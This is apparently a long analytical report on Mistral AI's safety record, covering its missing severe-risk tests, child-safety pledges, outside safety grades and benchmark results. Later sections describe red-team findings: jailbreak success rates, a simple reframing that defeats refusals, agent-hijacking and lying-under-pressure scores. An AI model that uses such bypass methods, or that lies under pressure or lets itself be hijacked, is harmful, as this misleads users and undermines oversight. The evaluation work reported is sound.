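Mistral's technical reports are more substantial, but its January 2024 paper on Mixtral and its June 2025 report on Magistral don't include tests for severe risks. The Mixtral paper measures social bias, and the Magistral report explains how the company trained a model to reason.

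Mistral may have included more safety information in the technical documents it offers customers. The page *Mistral Large 3.0* on its governance site has a set to download for Large 3, its flagship model of December 2025. The AI Act requires such documents to explain a model's capabilities and limitations, so they could include safety results. But it would be odd for Mistral to put reassuring results only there.

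Mistral's own classification may explain the gaps. On its governance site, *Mistral Medium 3.0*, a page that also covers later versions, classifies Medium 3.5 as a general-purpose model without systemic risk. Under that classification, the safety chapter of the code of practice doesn't apply to it.

The classification may be correct, but that isn't obvious. Medium 3.5 uses all 128 billion parameters for every token, so it would cross the Act's computing threshold at about 13 trillion training tokens, fewer than Moonshot used for Kimi K2 or Alibaba for Qwen3. Mistral either trained Medium 3.5 on noticeably less text than these competitors, persuaded the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk, or misclassified the model. It could settle the matter by publishing how much computing it used to train the model.

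OpenAI's August 2025 model card for gpt-oss is a fair comparison because that model's weights are also open. OpenAI tested whether gpt-oss could help with biological and chemical weapons, and how well it did in hacking exercises. It repeated the tests on copies it had fine-tuned for harm, and had outside experts review the method. It had only indirect evidence on loss of control, mainly tests of how well the model could do AI research. It reported nothing similar on radiological or nuclear weapons.

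The gpt-oss card is incomplete, and OpenAI assessed its own model. But readers can see which dangers OpenAI looked for, disagree with its methods and repeat some of the tests. Mistral has far less money and staff than OpenAI, which excuses a shorter report but not leaving the subject out, since Mistral had the resources to run many benchmarks that would help sell the model.

### The exception for child safety

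Mistral has been much more forthcoming about child sexual abuse. In *Child abuse prevention*, the company promises to remove abuse material from its training data, test its models throughout development for their ability to produce such material, and fix any problems before hosting the models. It also promises to check older models it still hosts and to publish reports on its progress.

It has published at least one such report. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) collects the companies' accounts of their first year. Mistral said that it uses its own classifiers to filter training data, avoids websites known for illegal content, and removes all nudity from the images it collects, partly so that staff don't have to look at them. It also said it had checked all of its datasets. Anthropic, by comparison, said it was still setting up a system to match its data against lists of known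 abuse images, though it released neither open models nor models that generate images.

Thorn, which published the report, did not audit any of these answers, and Mistral declined to disclose how accurate its classifiers are. Mistral also promised a child-safety section in its model cards, but the card for Medium 3.5 has none. The promise had no exception for models that produce only text, as Medium 3.5 does. Such models pose less danger than image generators, but Mistral's own definition of exploitation material includes written grooming and sextortion.

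Even so, Mistral did more on child safety than on the Seoul pledge, which it signed a month later. It filled in a questionnaire that Thorn sent to companies, but not the one about severe risks that the Future of Life Institute sent in 2026. This may be because people at Mistral see child abuse as a real problem but regard severe AI risks as science fiction.

### Who should be responsible

Mistral's documents are based on the view Mensch set out in 2023, that safety is mostly the responsibility of whoever deploys a model. Mistral AI states as principles in its usage policy that technology "should be as neutral as possible" and that "you should be empowered to define and use available and robust controls". When it launched the moderation service, Mistral AI called "system level guardrails" critical to protecting the products customers build.

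Mistral made the best argument for this view when it released Shieldstral. It pointed out that the same text can be fine in a tool for security researchers and harmful on a mental-health platform, so no single list of forbidden topics suits every product. This is true of most content that filters handle. A novelist may need to write about violence and a hospital may need to discuss overdoses frankly, and the publisher and the hospital know this better than Mistral does. A developer that imposed one set of rules on all of them would make its models worse and sometimes less safe.

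The argument is much weaker for catastrophic misuse. Very few settings call for a model to explain how to produce a nerve agent, and the people who run them don't rely on free downloadable models for their chemistry. How much a model has learned about pathogens, or how readily an agent gets around a restriction, depends heavily on training, which happens before any customer is involved. Customers can add safeguards but usually can't tell how strong they need to be.

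Other companies in the supply chain don't take over this job. NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-medium-3-5-128b* offers the model to developers with a notice that NVIDIA neither owns nor developed it. That is reasonable for a distributor. But if Mistral leaves safety to the deployer and the distributor points back to Mistral, a small company building on the model may reasonably assume that someone else has tested it.

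Mistral accepts part of this objection in its contracts. Under Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025), customers are responsible for their own products, but Mistral is the legal provider of its models. Mistral may withdraw a systemic-risk model if it decides a risk has become unacceptable. Customers must tell Mistral about serious incidents within 48 hours and agree not to report an incident to the authorities themselves unless the law requires it, which leaves Mistral to decide what regulators are told. These terms make sense only if a model can be dangerous in itself, but they bind only customers who have signed them.

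Mistral accepts the objection more fully for child abuse. There it takes responsibility for the training data and for testing the model. Mistral argues that if it doesn't test what its models can produce, "bad actors will do so regardless". This is a good reason, and it also applies to nerve agents and malware.

Mistral has good reasons to hire outside specialists to test for bioweapons knowledge and to keep the details private. Such testing takes rare expertise, and detailed results could help an attacker, whereas abuse material is illegal almost everywhere and fairly easy to recognise. But Mistral could still state on each model card which dangers it tested for, whether it tested the model with its refusals removed, and whether the results worried it. The deployers it wants to rely on would need at least that much information to do their part.

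## How outside experts grade Mistral's safety practices

Two organisations, SaferAI in 2024 and the Future of Life Institute in 2026, graded Mistral against other AI companies on safety. Mistral came at or near the bottom both times. Both relied mainly on what companies publish, and Mistral publishes very little about severe risks.

### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, released its first ratings in October 2024. It graded six companies on how they red-team their models, identify what could go wrong and reduce the risk, according to Chow's *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* (2024). It assessed the companies' procedures and did no red teaming itself. Anthropic came first with 2.2 out of 5, which SaferAI called "moderate". SaferAI rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak" and Meta and Mistral "very weak". xAI came last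 with zero.

Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, said xAI got the lowest possible score because it had barely published anything about managing risk. He hoped this would change within six months. Of the three companies at the bottom of that ranking, Meta and xAI have since published safety frameworks and Mistral has not.

In 2025 SaferAI scored AI companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria, such as whether a company tests its models with third parties and whether it discloses how often it evaluates them. According to Semafor, a framework got 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% on one it met in exemplary fashion. SaferAI's ranking, updated in July 2026, still covers only public frameworks, so Mistral would have to publish one to get a score.

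This awkwardly leaves companies that publish nothing out of the comparison, while those that publish poor frameworks get low percentages. Campos told Semafor that AI companies at first "weren't even writing down their plans". As far as outsiders can tell, Mistral still hasn't done so.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The AI Safety Index is a report card that the Future of Life Institute publishes about twice a year. The July 2026 edition was its fourth and the first to include Mistral. It covers nine companies and has 37 indicators, each a topic on which the institute's staff gather facts, such as whether a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its models. The indicators fall into six domains:

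- **Risk assessment:** whether the company tests its models for dangerous abilities, and whether outsiders check the tests.
- **Current harms:** how the models do on safety benchmarks, and the company's record on incidents, privacy and military use.
- **Safety frameworks:** how good the company's published framework is.
- **Existential safety:** whether it has a plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people, and does research towards one.
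- **Governance and accountability:** whether its legal structure puts safety ahead of profit, and whether employees can safely raise concerns.
- **Information sharing:** what it discloses, which voluntary commitments it has joined, and what it says about risk and regulation.

The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, press reports and a survey emailed to the companies on 20 April. They gave it to seven outside reviewers, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford; and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Each reviewer graded the domains closest to their expertise, using a written scale that defined each letter grade. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain grades.

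| Domain | Anthropic | Z.ai | xAI | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | F | D- | F | F |
| Current harms | B- | C- | F | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | D- | D | F | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | F | F | F | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | D | D | D- | D- |
| **Overall score** | **2.66 (C+)** | **0.88 (D-)** | **0.65 (F)** | **0.47 (F)** | **0.33 (F)** |

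The scale runs from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. Anthropic's C+ was the highest grade, so the reviewers rated no company highly. The institute noted the irony that Europe leads in regulating AI safety while its top AI company, Mistral, came last.

### How five Fs and a D- make 0.33

Mistral's score would be lower if an F always counted as zero. A D- is worth 0.7 on the usual American scale, so a single D- averaged across six domains comes to about 0.12.

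The difference comes from rounding. The institute calculates scores from the reviewers' individual grades and seems to give each company the highest letter its score reaches. Anthropic's 2.66, for example, is a C+ because a B- starts at 2.7. An F covers everything from 0 to just under 0.7. If three reviewers give a company an F in a domain and a fourth gives it a D, worth 1.0, the average is 0.25 and the published letter is still an F.

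Mistral earned some credit even in the five domains where it got an F. Its overall score of 0.33 means that its six domain scores add up to about 1.98. Its D- in information sharing accounts for between 0.7 and 1.0 of that, which leaves 0.98 to 1.28 for the other five domains, or an average of 0.20 to 0.26 each. So at least one reviewer gave Mistral better than an F in at least one of those five domains. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, but it says that companies without a framework got a little credit in the framework domain for having signed safety commitments.

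Some of the gaps are small. DeepSeek's average was 0.14 higher than Mistral's, a difference of 0.84 points across the six domains. If four reviewers graded each domain, Mistral would have overtaken DeepSeek with a D instead of an F on four of its 24 individual grades. The gap between Mistral and Anthropic is far too large for a few grades to close.

### What the reviewers had in front of them

For risk assessment, the Future of Life Institute looked for tests of whether Mistral Large 3 could help with biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, do AI research on its own, scheme against its developers or manipulate people. It found no mention of any such tests. It also found no outside testing before release and no bug bounty, a programme that pays people who find flaws.

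Every company shared two of Mistral's gaps. None had independent experts review its safety evaluations, and none reported a human uplift trial on the model that the institute examined. In such a trial, researchers compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help. Mistral trailed the leaders on the other four indicators, which cover testing for dangerous abilities, explaining how the testers drew those abilities out, letting outsiders test before release, and paying for reports of flaws.

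Some of what the leaders do isn't very expensive. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts try to get the model's help with known weapons. Results that are uncomfortable to publish can also be more useful to read. Meta reported that its model Muse Spark reached the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons until Meta added safeguards. Nobody outside Mistral knows whether Large 3, which anyone can download, would reach a similar threshold.

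Mistral's entry on safety frameworks was short because the company had none. The institute's staff filled its column with passages from the Seoul pledge, repeatedly noting that these were only for reference. Z.ai and Alibaba had no framework either, but each got a D-, partly because reviewers credited their dedicated safety teams. Z.ai had told the institute that more than ten technical staff work on product safety. Mistral may have a comparable team, but it didn't answer the survey that asked about one.

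In existential safety, the panel found little sign that Mistral had engaged with the subject or had a credible strategy. In its written recommendation, the panel said that Mistral's leaders downplay the risk instead of explaining how they would keep advanced AI under control. Mistral was one of six companies, out of nine, that got an F. The reviewers found no explicit strategy at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind either, but graded them higher for their research and their support of outside researchers. Mistral could fairly say that it supports outside researchers too, by giving them the weights of its best models, since the indicator for that support covers access to models.

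The governance grade is based on the least evidence. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, and Meta and Google DeepMind had shared details of theirs or published something close to one. Some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Others noted that there were no reports of whistleblowers or retaliation at these companies, which could mean that employees are content or afraid to speak.

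EU law requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal channel for whistleblowers and forbids retaliation against people who use it. Mistral is far bigger than that, so it almost certainly has such a channel. Outsiders can't see whether its policy covers concerns such as a model being too dangerous to release, or who would receive those concerns. The reviewers also looked for anyone with the power to put safety ahead of profit. OpenAI's board has a safety committee that can reverse a decision to release a model. The panel asked Mistral to publish how it governs safety, which would show whether anyone there has that power.

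Mistral's best grade was in information sharing, where the institute counts its signatures on the Seoul pledge and the EU's code of practice. But Mistral disclosed neither the standing instructions it gives its deployed models nor a specification of how they should behave. Anthropic disclosed both, and OpenAI disclosed a specification. The panel also found Mistral the most dismissive of severe risks among the nine companies.

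The panel gave Mistral an F in current harms, mainly because of weak results on safety benchmarks. The institute also lists one incident for Mistral in this domain. In May 2026 the hacking group TeamPCP stole 450 repositories of the company's source code and training data and threatened to leak them unless somebody bought them. Mistral confirmed a breach but said it hadn't affected core systems or user data. Mistral's models didn't cause the incident, but a company that loses its source code may also have trouble protecting a model it has decided not to release.

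xAI also got an F for current harms, for a very different reason. Researchers estimated that its Grok chatbot had produced about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, including around 23,000 of children. The institute lists nothing remotely like that for Mistral, and it is odd that the two companies have the same letter.

Defence brings in 10–15% of Mistral's revenue, and the company has worked with the armed forces of France, Luxembourg and Singapore. In February 2025 it announced a partnership with Helsing, a German maker of strike drones, to build models that help defence systems interpret their surroundings and speed up battlefield decisions. Mensch has indicated that customers could build small Mistral models into autonomous weapons. Reviewers don't seem to have marked Mistral down for this, since they explicitly weighed only Anthropic's military work.

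The panel made three recommendations to Mistral: publish a safety framework and governance structure, engage seriously with existential safety, and improve its weak benchmark results. The first would be the easiest to follow, but it would raise the grade only slightly. xAI's framework got a D although it doesn't specify who decides whether to release a model. If Mistral had published a framework that earned the same grade, its overall score would have risen by about 0.2 at most, which might have put it ahead of DeepSeek but would still have been a failing score.

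### The problem of silence

The Future of Life Institute admits that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also has to take companies' official reports as true. Both limits favour companies that publish a lot, and large American companies have more staff to write reports.

The survey was meant to reduce this problem. Many of its 35 questions were about things companies rarely publish, such as whistleblowing procedures and the terms on which outsiders test models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, but Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI didn't. Mistral may have been short of staff, seen no reason to help a campaign group grade it, or had nothing good to report.

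Mistral lost credit twice by not answering the survey, since answering is itself an indicator under information sharing. But that doesn't explain most of its result. Alibaba didn't answer either and scored 0.87, almost exactly the same as Z.ai, which did.

Mistral's silence matters more on some topics than on others. By not publishing a framework, Mistral broke its Seoul pledge, whatever it does internally. The lack of published dangerous-capability tests is harder to interpret, because Mistral could have run them and kept the results private. Its silence on whistleblowing is the weakest evidence of its actual practices, because most companies don't publish their internal procedures.

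The reviewers' scale makes the problem worse because an F in risk assessment combines two claims: "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled." The evidence supports the first, at least for assessments the public can see, but not the second, which is about what happens in the world. A reviewer who accepts only the first claim still has no better grade to give.

### Who chose the companies and the questions

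Mistral ranked last of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, which doesn't cover the whole industry. The institute chose companies by their place on a public leaderboard of models, their continued investment in advanced AI, and their region. It wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral was the only European company included, and the institute doesn't say whether it would have qualified on its models alone. The index left out many developers with no framework, such as China's MiniMax, so it doesn't show how Mistral compares with them. It also can't show whether Mistral's practices are getting better or worse, because this was the company's first appearance.

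The institute deliberately graded companies of every size against the same absolute standards, though a smaller company might object to sharing a scale with Google. Absolute standards make sense for assessing risk, since a dangerous model is no safer for having come from a small firm, but they are less suited to judging effort. Comparing Mistral with companies of a similar size would better show how hard it tries.

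The institute's own views are a more serious problem. It campaigns for action on extreme AI risk, and on some indicators it gives companies credit for agreeing with it. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. Another is whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks and warn others about them. This is partly a test of opinion, because leaders who sincerely think the risks are fiction lose marks for saying so.

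The existential safety domain is also based on the premise that the companies are trying to build AGI or superintelligence. OpenAI says it is, but Mensch says he doesn't believe in AGI, so Mistral unsurprisingly has no published plan for controlling it. The missing plan matters if Mensch is wrong about where the technology is going, which means the grade depends on a question he and the institute disagree about.

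The institute picked the seven outside reviewers. One of them, David Krueger, initiated a well-known public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and Russell has warned about loss of control for years. None of the seven is known for thinking such risks are overblown. Still, they didn't reward companies for expressing concern alone. They called Anthropic's plan for advanced AI "entirely inadequate", and one complained that the usual list of dangerous abilities is too narrow and out of touch with harms that are already killing people.

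SaferAI's low rating of Mistral adds less support than an independent rating would, because SaferAI is close in outlook to the Future of Life Institute and shares some of its evidence. SaferAI supplied the indicators and much of the evidence for the safety frameworks domain of the institute's index, although the index's reviewers did the scoring. One of SaferAI's main funders, according to Chow, is the investor Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the institute. SaferAI is French, however, so its rating is hard to attribute to American hostility towards a European rival.

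### How much the weights matter

The Future of Life Institute set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer could base a current-harms grade mostly on benchmarks and another on lawsuits or military contracts. This lets experts ignore indicators they think are poor, including those that measure whether a company agrees with the institute. But outsiders can't reconstruct a grade or tell which facts affected it.

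The choice of indicators also matters, because none of the 37 covers keeping child abuse material out of training data, which is the work Mistral has documented best.

The research also looks thinner for Mistral than for the leaders. The entry on whether companies protect their models' safeguards correctly says that Mistral released Large 3's weights, but it cites a Google search as the source, which suggests that nobody spent long on that part of Mistral's column.

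The indicators most open to the charge of bias are in the existential safety and information sharing domains. Without those two domains, Mistral is the only one of the nine companies with an F in all four that remain, so bias in the disputed domains would not account for its poor result. Removing information sharing would lower Mistral's average, because that was its best domain.

### Mistral's reply

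Mistral responded publicly that the Future of Life Institute's approach penalises open models. This is partly true. On one indicator, the institute marks companies down if users can remove a model's safeguards, which is always possible with open weights. But open models gain on another indicator, because the institute counts it as good for privacy when users can run a powerful model on their own machines.

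Z.ai and DeepSeek are a better test of the complaint, because they also release the weights of their best models. Both scored higher than Mistral, and Z.ai's score was more than twice Mistral's. Open release may well have lowered all three companies' scores, but it can't explain why Mistral scored below the other two.

The reply also doesn't address the facts that hurt Mistral's grade most. When the institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, Mistral had no public safety framework, no published tests for severe risks, no known outside testing before release and no bug bounty. It could have had all of these while keeping its weights open. Anyone can check these facts without trusting the institute or sharing its views on extinction. They also apply to Medium 3.5, the newest model Mistral had released by then.

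Mistral's last-place ranking is less certain. Its letter grades match DeepSeek's in every domain except current harms, where DeepSeek got a D- and Mistral an F. The reviewers based that F largely on how Mistral's models behaved in tests, so whether Mistral deserved to come last depends a good deal on how reliable those tests are.

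## What tests of Mistral's models have found

The most common way to test a model's safety is to send it hundreds of harmful requests and count how many it refuses. The result depends heavily on the wording. Some testers ask plainly, while others disguise the requests to get around the model's trained refusals. Mistral's models have often done fairly well on plain requests but usually badly on disguised ones.

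### The benchmarks behind the F

The AI Safety Index reviewers gave Mistral an F for current harms, mainly because of its scores on four sets of benchmarks. Staff at the Future of Life Institute collected the scores of each company's leading model in May 2026, and Mistral's was Large 3. Anthropic, which makes Claude, received the best overall grade, and DeepSeek's model has open weights, as Large 3 does.

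| Benchmark | What it measures | Mistral Large 3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | Refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones, avoiding social bias | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| AIR-Bench | Share of requests refused, out of 5,694 that break laws or company policies | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| TrustLLM | Truthfulness, safety, fairness, privacy, ethics and robustness | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
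| Center for AI Safety dashboard (lower is better) | Six tests, including resistance to hijacking, lying under pressure and refusing dangerous virology questions | 69.3 | 60.2 | 34.8 |

The first three are scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best, and the dashboard is scored from 0 to 100, where 0 is best. Meta's model had no scores. Of the other eight companies, Mistral had the worst average on each of the four.

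Stanford researchers' HELM Safety benchmark averages the scores from five tests. Large 3 did respectably on three of them, scoring 0.91 on simple harmful requests, 0.90 on an older collection of attempts to provoke a model, and 0.94, the same as Claude, on a test that also penalises refusing harmless requests. But on HarmBench, which measures resistance to more deliberate attacks, it scored 0.47, against 0.68 for DeepSeek and 0.94 for Claude.

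The fifth test, BBQ, uses multiple-choice questions about social groups to check whether a model relies on stereotypes. Large 3 scored 0.14, though random guessing among the three options would score about 0.33. The scoring software accepts only exact matches, so Large 3 probably gave many of its answers in the wrong format. Google's Gemini scored zero, probably for the same reason, but the institute excluded that zero from Gemini's average while counting Mistral's 0.14. If it had counted the zero, Gemini's average would have been 0.70 instead of 0.87, barely above Mistral's. If it had excluded BBQ for every company, Mistral's average would have been 0.81, overtaking Z.ai's 0.77.

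This error made Mistral look worse on one benchmark, but it doesn't affect the other three. On AIR-Bench, Large 3 refused 21% of the requests in the category that includes cybersecurity, while DeepSeek refused 70% and Claude 75%. Some of this gap may be deliberate. AIR-Bench has 314 kinds of forbidden request, drawn from government regulations and many companies' policies, and Mistral doesn't think a model's developer should forbid everything on such a list. A company that sells models to security teams also has a reason to let those models discuss hacking.

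The virology test is the most relevant of these to catastrophic risk. Experts identified questions about laboratory work with viruses that models should refuse to answer because the answers could help someone do harm. Mistral's Large 3 and DeepSeek's model refused none of them, and Google's and Alibaba's models refused about 0.5%. OpenAI's model refused 16%, xAI's 56% and Claude 58%.

Two other tests on the dashboard relate to whether people can keep control of a model. In one, attackers try to make an AI agent leak secrets or disobey its instructions. Mistral and DeepSeek both scored about 91, compared with 44.5 for Claude. The other measures how readily a model lies under pressure. Mistral scored 58.6, the worst of the eight, compared with 32.6 for DeepSeek and 17.1 for Claude. Mensch is right that businesses should monitor their agents, and these scores suggest that businesses using Mistral's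 agents need to monitor them more closely than most.

### AILuminate: plain requests and an added filter

Mistral looks better in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, usually called AILuminate. MLCommons is an industry group that develops standard tests for AI. AILuminate's prompts imitate users with little or moderate knowledge of the subject who have bad intentions or are at risk of self-harm. They cover 12 hazards, including child sexual exploitation and CBRN weapons. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* reports more than 24,000 prompts in each language, half of them private so that developers can't prepare for the official test.

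Other AI models then judge which answers break the rules. MLCommons compares the system's share of bad answers with that of a reference, which it makes by combining the results of the two safest small open-weight models. A system gets "Very Good" if its share is less than half the reference's, "Good" if it is up to one and a half times the reference's, and "Fair" if it is up to three times.

| System | Language | Grade |
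|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, February 2024 | English | Very Good |
| Mistral Large, November 2024 | English | Fair |
| Mistral Large, November 2024, with output moderation | English | Good |
| Mistral Large, November 2024, with output moderation | French | Very Good |
| Ministral 8B, October 2024 | English | Fair |
| Ministral 8B, October 2024, with output moderation | English | Good |

Output moderation, a filter on the model's answers, raised both newer models by one grade in English, which put Mistral Large level with OpenAI's GPT-4o. This partly supports Mensch's claim that a permissive model can be part of a reasonably safe product. But the "Fair" grades better reflect what people get without the filter.

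The February 2024 model is the only Mistral model rated "Very Good" whose name doesn't mention a filter. It isn't clear why it did better than its successor. Mistral may have made the later model less likely to refuse, or the two tests may have differed.

A system can comply with one weapons request in ten and still get "Very Good" for that hazard. In English, the grade allows up to about 12% bad answers to weapons prompts, according to the scale in MLCommons' *Mistralai Mistral Large 2402*. The limit in French is about 15%, according to MLCommons' *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)*. MLCommons warns that a good result shows only that the test found no critical weakness, not that the model is safe.

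Mistral deserves some credit for appearing in the French results at all. MLCommons left out a qualifying model from each of xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA because the companies had forbidden such testing or asked it not to publish the results.

These grades don't measure resistance to a determined attacker. MLCommons tests that with a separate benchmark, which combines the same kind of harmful request with various methods of getting round a model's refusals. MLCommons reports that all 39 systems it tested did worse under attack than on plain requests. Its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* doesn't identify the systems, so the results can't be used to assess Mistral in particular.

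AILuminate also leaves out long conversations, because its testers send one prompt and judge one answer. A person who gets a refusal can try again or work up to the dangerous question gradually. In Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026), multi-turn attacks succeeded 55 percentage points more often than single-turn attacks against Gemini 3 Pro, but 35 points less often against one Amazon model. Cisco sells protection against such attacks, but its criticism of single-prompt tests is reasonable and also applies to HarmBench and TrustLLM.

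### Enkrypt AI's attack on the Pixtral models

The most alarming figures about Mistral's models come from Enkrypt AI, an American company that ran adversarial tests on two of them, Pixtral-12B and the much larger Pixtral-Large, in the spring of 2025. Both models accept images as well as text. Enkrypt accessed Pixtral-12B through Mistral's own platform and Pixtral-Large through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, and compared them with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

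Enkrypt AI's *Multimodal Mistral Red Teaming Report* (2025) describes 500 prompts about child sexual exploitation and 200 about CBRN weapons. Enkrypt wrote them to imitate the ways people try to get past safeguards, and paired each with an image. The models replied only in text, and people reviewed the answers and counted how often the attacks had worked.

On average, 68% of the prompts drew harmful content from the Mistral models, rising to 90% for CBRN prompts. Enkrypt reported that the models were 60 times as likely as the two rivals to produce child exploitation content and 18 to 40 times as likely to produce dangerous CBRN content.

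Enkrypt has a commercial interest in these results. Its press release describes it as a provider of AI safety and compliance products (Enkrypt AI, 2025), and its advice to Mistral's customers includes continuous red teaming, filters and monitoring, which are much the same as what it sells. It also chose the prompts, wrote the judging rules and picked the rival models. The results could still be correct, and other tests also found Mistral's models weak under attack, but Enkrypt's commercial interest and control over the test are reasons to pay more attention to how it got its numbers than to the headline.

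The judging was strict in some places. For child exploitation, the reviewers looked for implicit compliance, suggestive language or a failure to end the discussion, so an answer could count against the model without containing usable advice. That standard is sensible for a subject where even partial compliance is unwelcome, but it means the rate includes answers of very different seriousness.

Mistral told Euronews that it had a zero-tolerance policy on child safety and would study the report in detail. It also said that red teaming for abuse material was essential and that "we are partnering with Thorn" on it. Thorn replied that it was in discussions with Mistral but was not currently working with it on any red teaming. Davies reports both statements in *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation*.

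Mistral's answer is hard to reconcile with Thorn's. Mistral was also hosting Pixtral-12B when Enkrypt tested it, despite promising in 2024 to fix such problems before hosting a model. Mistral has documented child safety better than any other risk, but its account of its methods still revealed little about how its models behave.

### How a low baseline makes a large multiple

A multiple such as "60 times" depends on two rates, and here the rivals' rate is tiny. A rough calculation shows how tiny.

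Enkrypt reports an average success rate of 68% and a CBRN rate of 90%. If the average weights all 700 prompts equally, 180 of the 476 successes came from the 200 CBRN prompts and 296 from the 500 child exploitation prompts, which puts the child exploitation rate at 59%. If Enkrypt instead averaged the two category rates, the child exploitation rate is 46%. Dividing these rates by Enkrypt's multiples gives only rough figures for the rivals, because Enkrypt sometimes gives a multiple for Pixtral-Large alone and sometimes for both models.

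| Category | Mistral models' rate | Reported multiple | Implied rate for the rivals | Implied number of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation | 46–59% | 60 | 0.8–1.0% | 4 or 5 of 500 |
| CBRN, higher multiple | 90% | 40 | 2.3% | 4 or 5 of 200 |
| CBRN, lower multiple | 90% | 18 | 5% | 10 of 200 |

The difference between "18 times" and "40 times" comes from the rivals answering five or six more prompts out of 200. If they had failed on ten of the child exploitation prompts instead of five, the headline figure would have been "30 times", even with the same results for Mistral's models. The failure rates are a better guide than the multiples. Mistral's models failed on about half of one set of prompts and nearly all of the other, while GPT-4o and Claude failed on very few of either.

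The gap between Mistral and GPT-4o looks much smaller on AILuminate, which graded GPT-4o "Good" and the unfiltered Mistral Large of November 2024 "Fair". Given the range each grade covers, Mistral Large gave at most about six times as many bad answers as GPT-4o, and possibly only slightly more. Pixtral-Large is closely related to that model and was built for images as well as text.

Both results can be right. AILuminate's prompts are plain, and most developers train their models to recognise plain requests, so the scores are close together. Enkrypt designed its prompts to test whether refusals hold when someone tries to get around them, and OpenAI and Anthropic had put far more work into making them hold. A bank choosing a model for its customer helpline should look mainly at AILuminate, because few customers will attack the helpline, and the bank can add a filter. Someone worried about terrorists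 should look at Enkrypt's results, since a terrorist who gets a refusal will presumably try again.

### Older and newer models under attack

Some later tests suggest that Mistral has improved its models' response to plain requests without making them much harder to manipulate.

*Hannibal Mistral*, a small study from May 2026, tested several of Mistral's models on 30 requests from a standard collection. Ministral 8B (December 2025) refused 77% of them. Mistral Small (March 2026) and Medium 3.5 refused 93–97%, about the same as open models from Google, Microsoft and others.

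The author then sent the requests again with one simple change of framing. On a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (most harmful), the scores of the newest Mistral models rose from 0.03–0.04 to about 0.5. Scores for the other companies' models barely changed, averaging about 0.04. Every Mistral model in the study had the same weakness, regardless of size or age. Mistral's own chatbot had it too, though sometimes only after a second or third attempt, and the author tested the chatbot less thoroughly.

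The sample was only 30 requests, so the improvement in plain refusals, about five or six more, could be partly luck. The effect of the reframing is much too large for luck to explain. The author also read a sample of the worst answers to check that they contained real content and not just menacing language. But the study tested Medium 3.5 only against fairly small models, so it doesn't show how Medium 3.5 compares with the best closed models, and no one else appears to have repeated the whole experiment.

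*Evaluating Mistral 7B Instruct Jailbreak Vulnerabilities*, a 2026 conference paper, tested a later version of Mistral's first model with 3,200 adversarial prompts. The attacks succeeded 74.2% of the time overall and 87.5% of the time for prompts about child abuse. These results are useful mainly as a reminder that old open-weight models stay in use.

These researchers used software to detect refusals, so their success rate mostly measures how often the model did not refuse. Some of the answers counted as successes may have been nonsense, which a seven-billion-parameter model can produce.

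None of these tests covers Large 4. The newest Mistral model they cover is Medium 3.5, which came out about five months earlier. Large 4 may not have exactly the same weaknesses, since Mistral's refusals of plain requests seem to have improved between the end of 2025 and the spring of 2026.

### The Estonian propaganda test

The near-term threat Mensch takes seriously is mass influence over opinion, so he might answer that tests about nerve agents and viruses measure the wrong danger. Mistral did poorly on a test, published in June 2026, of something close to mass influence.

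The Institute of the Estonian Language, which the Estonian government funds, tested 60 models to see which ones repeat Russian propaganda, according to Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026). The institute asked the models 75 questions in English, Russian and Estonian. The questions covered 14 themes, such as the claim that Russia is legitimately evacuating Ukrainian children from war zones. Some questions were neutral, some biased and some manipulative.

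Each answer got a score from 1, for repeating the propaganda, to 5, for a balanced reply. Trabucchi's *European AI and the propaganda test* reports that Mistral's best model came 47th and that all four of its models scored below 40%. The top model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 95.2, according to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*.

*New report raises concerns over Russian propaganda spread by Europe's flagship AI* (Desmarais, 2026) adds that at least 12 of Mistral's answers referred to sanctioned outlets such as Russia Today and Sputnik. If each of the four models answered every question once in each language, that is 12 out of 900 answers, or a little over 1%. The low scores therefore mostly reflect what the models said rather than which outlets they mentioned.

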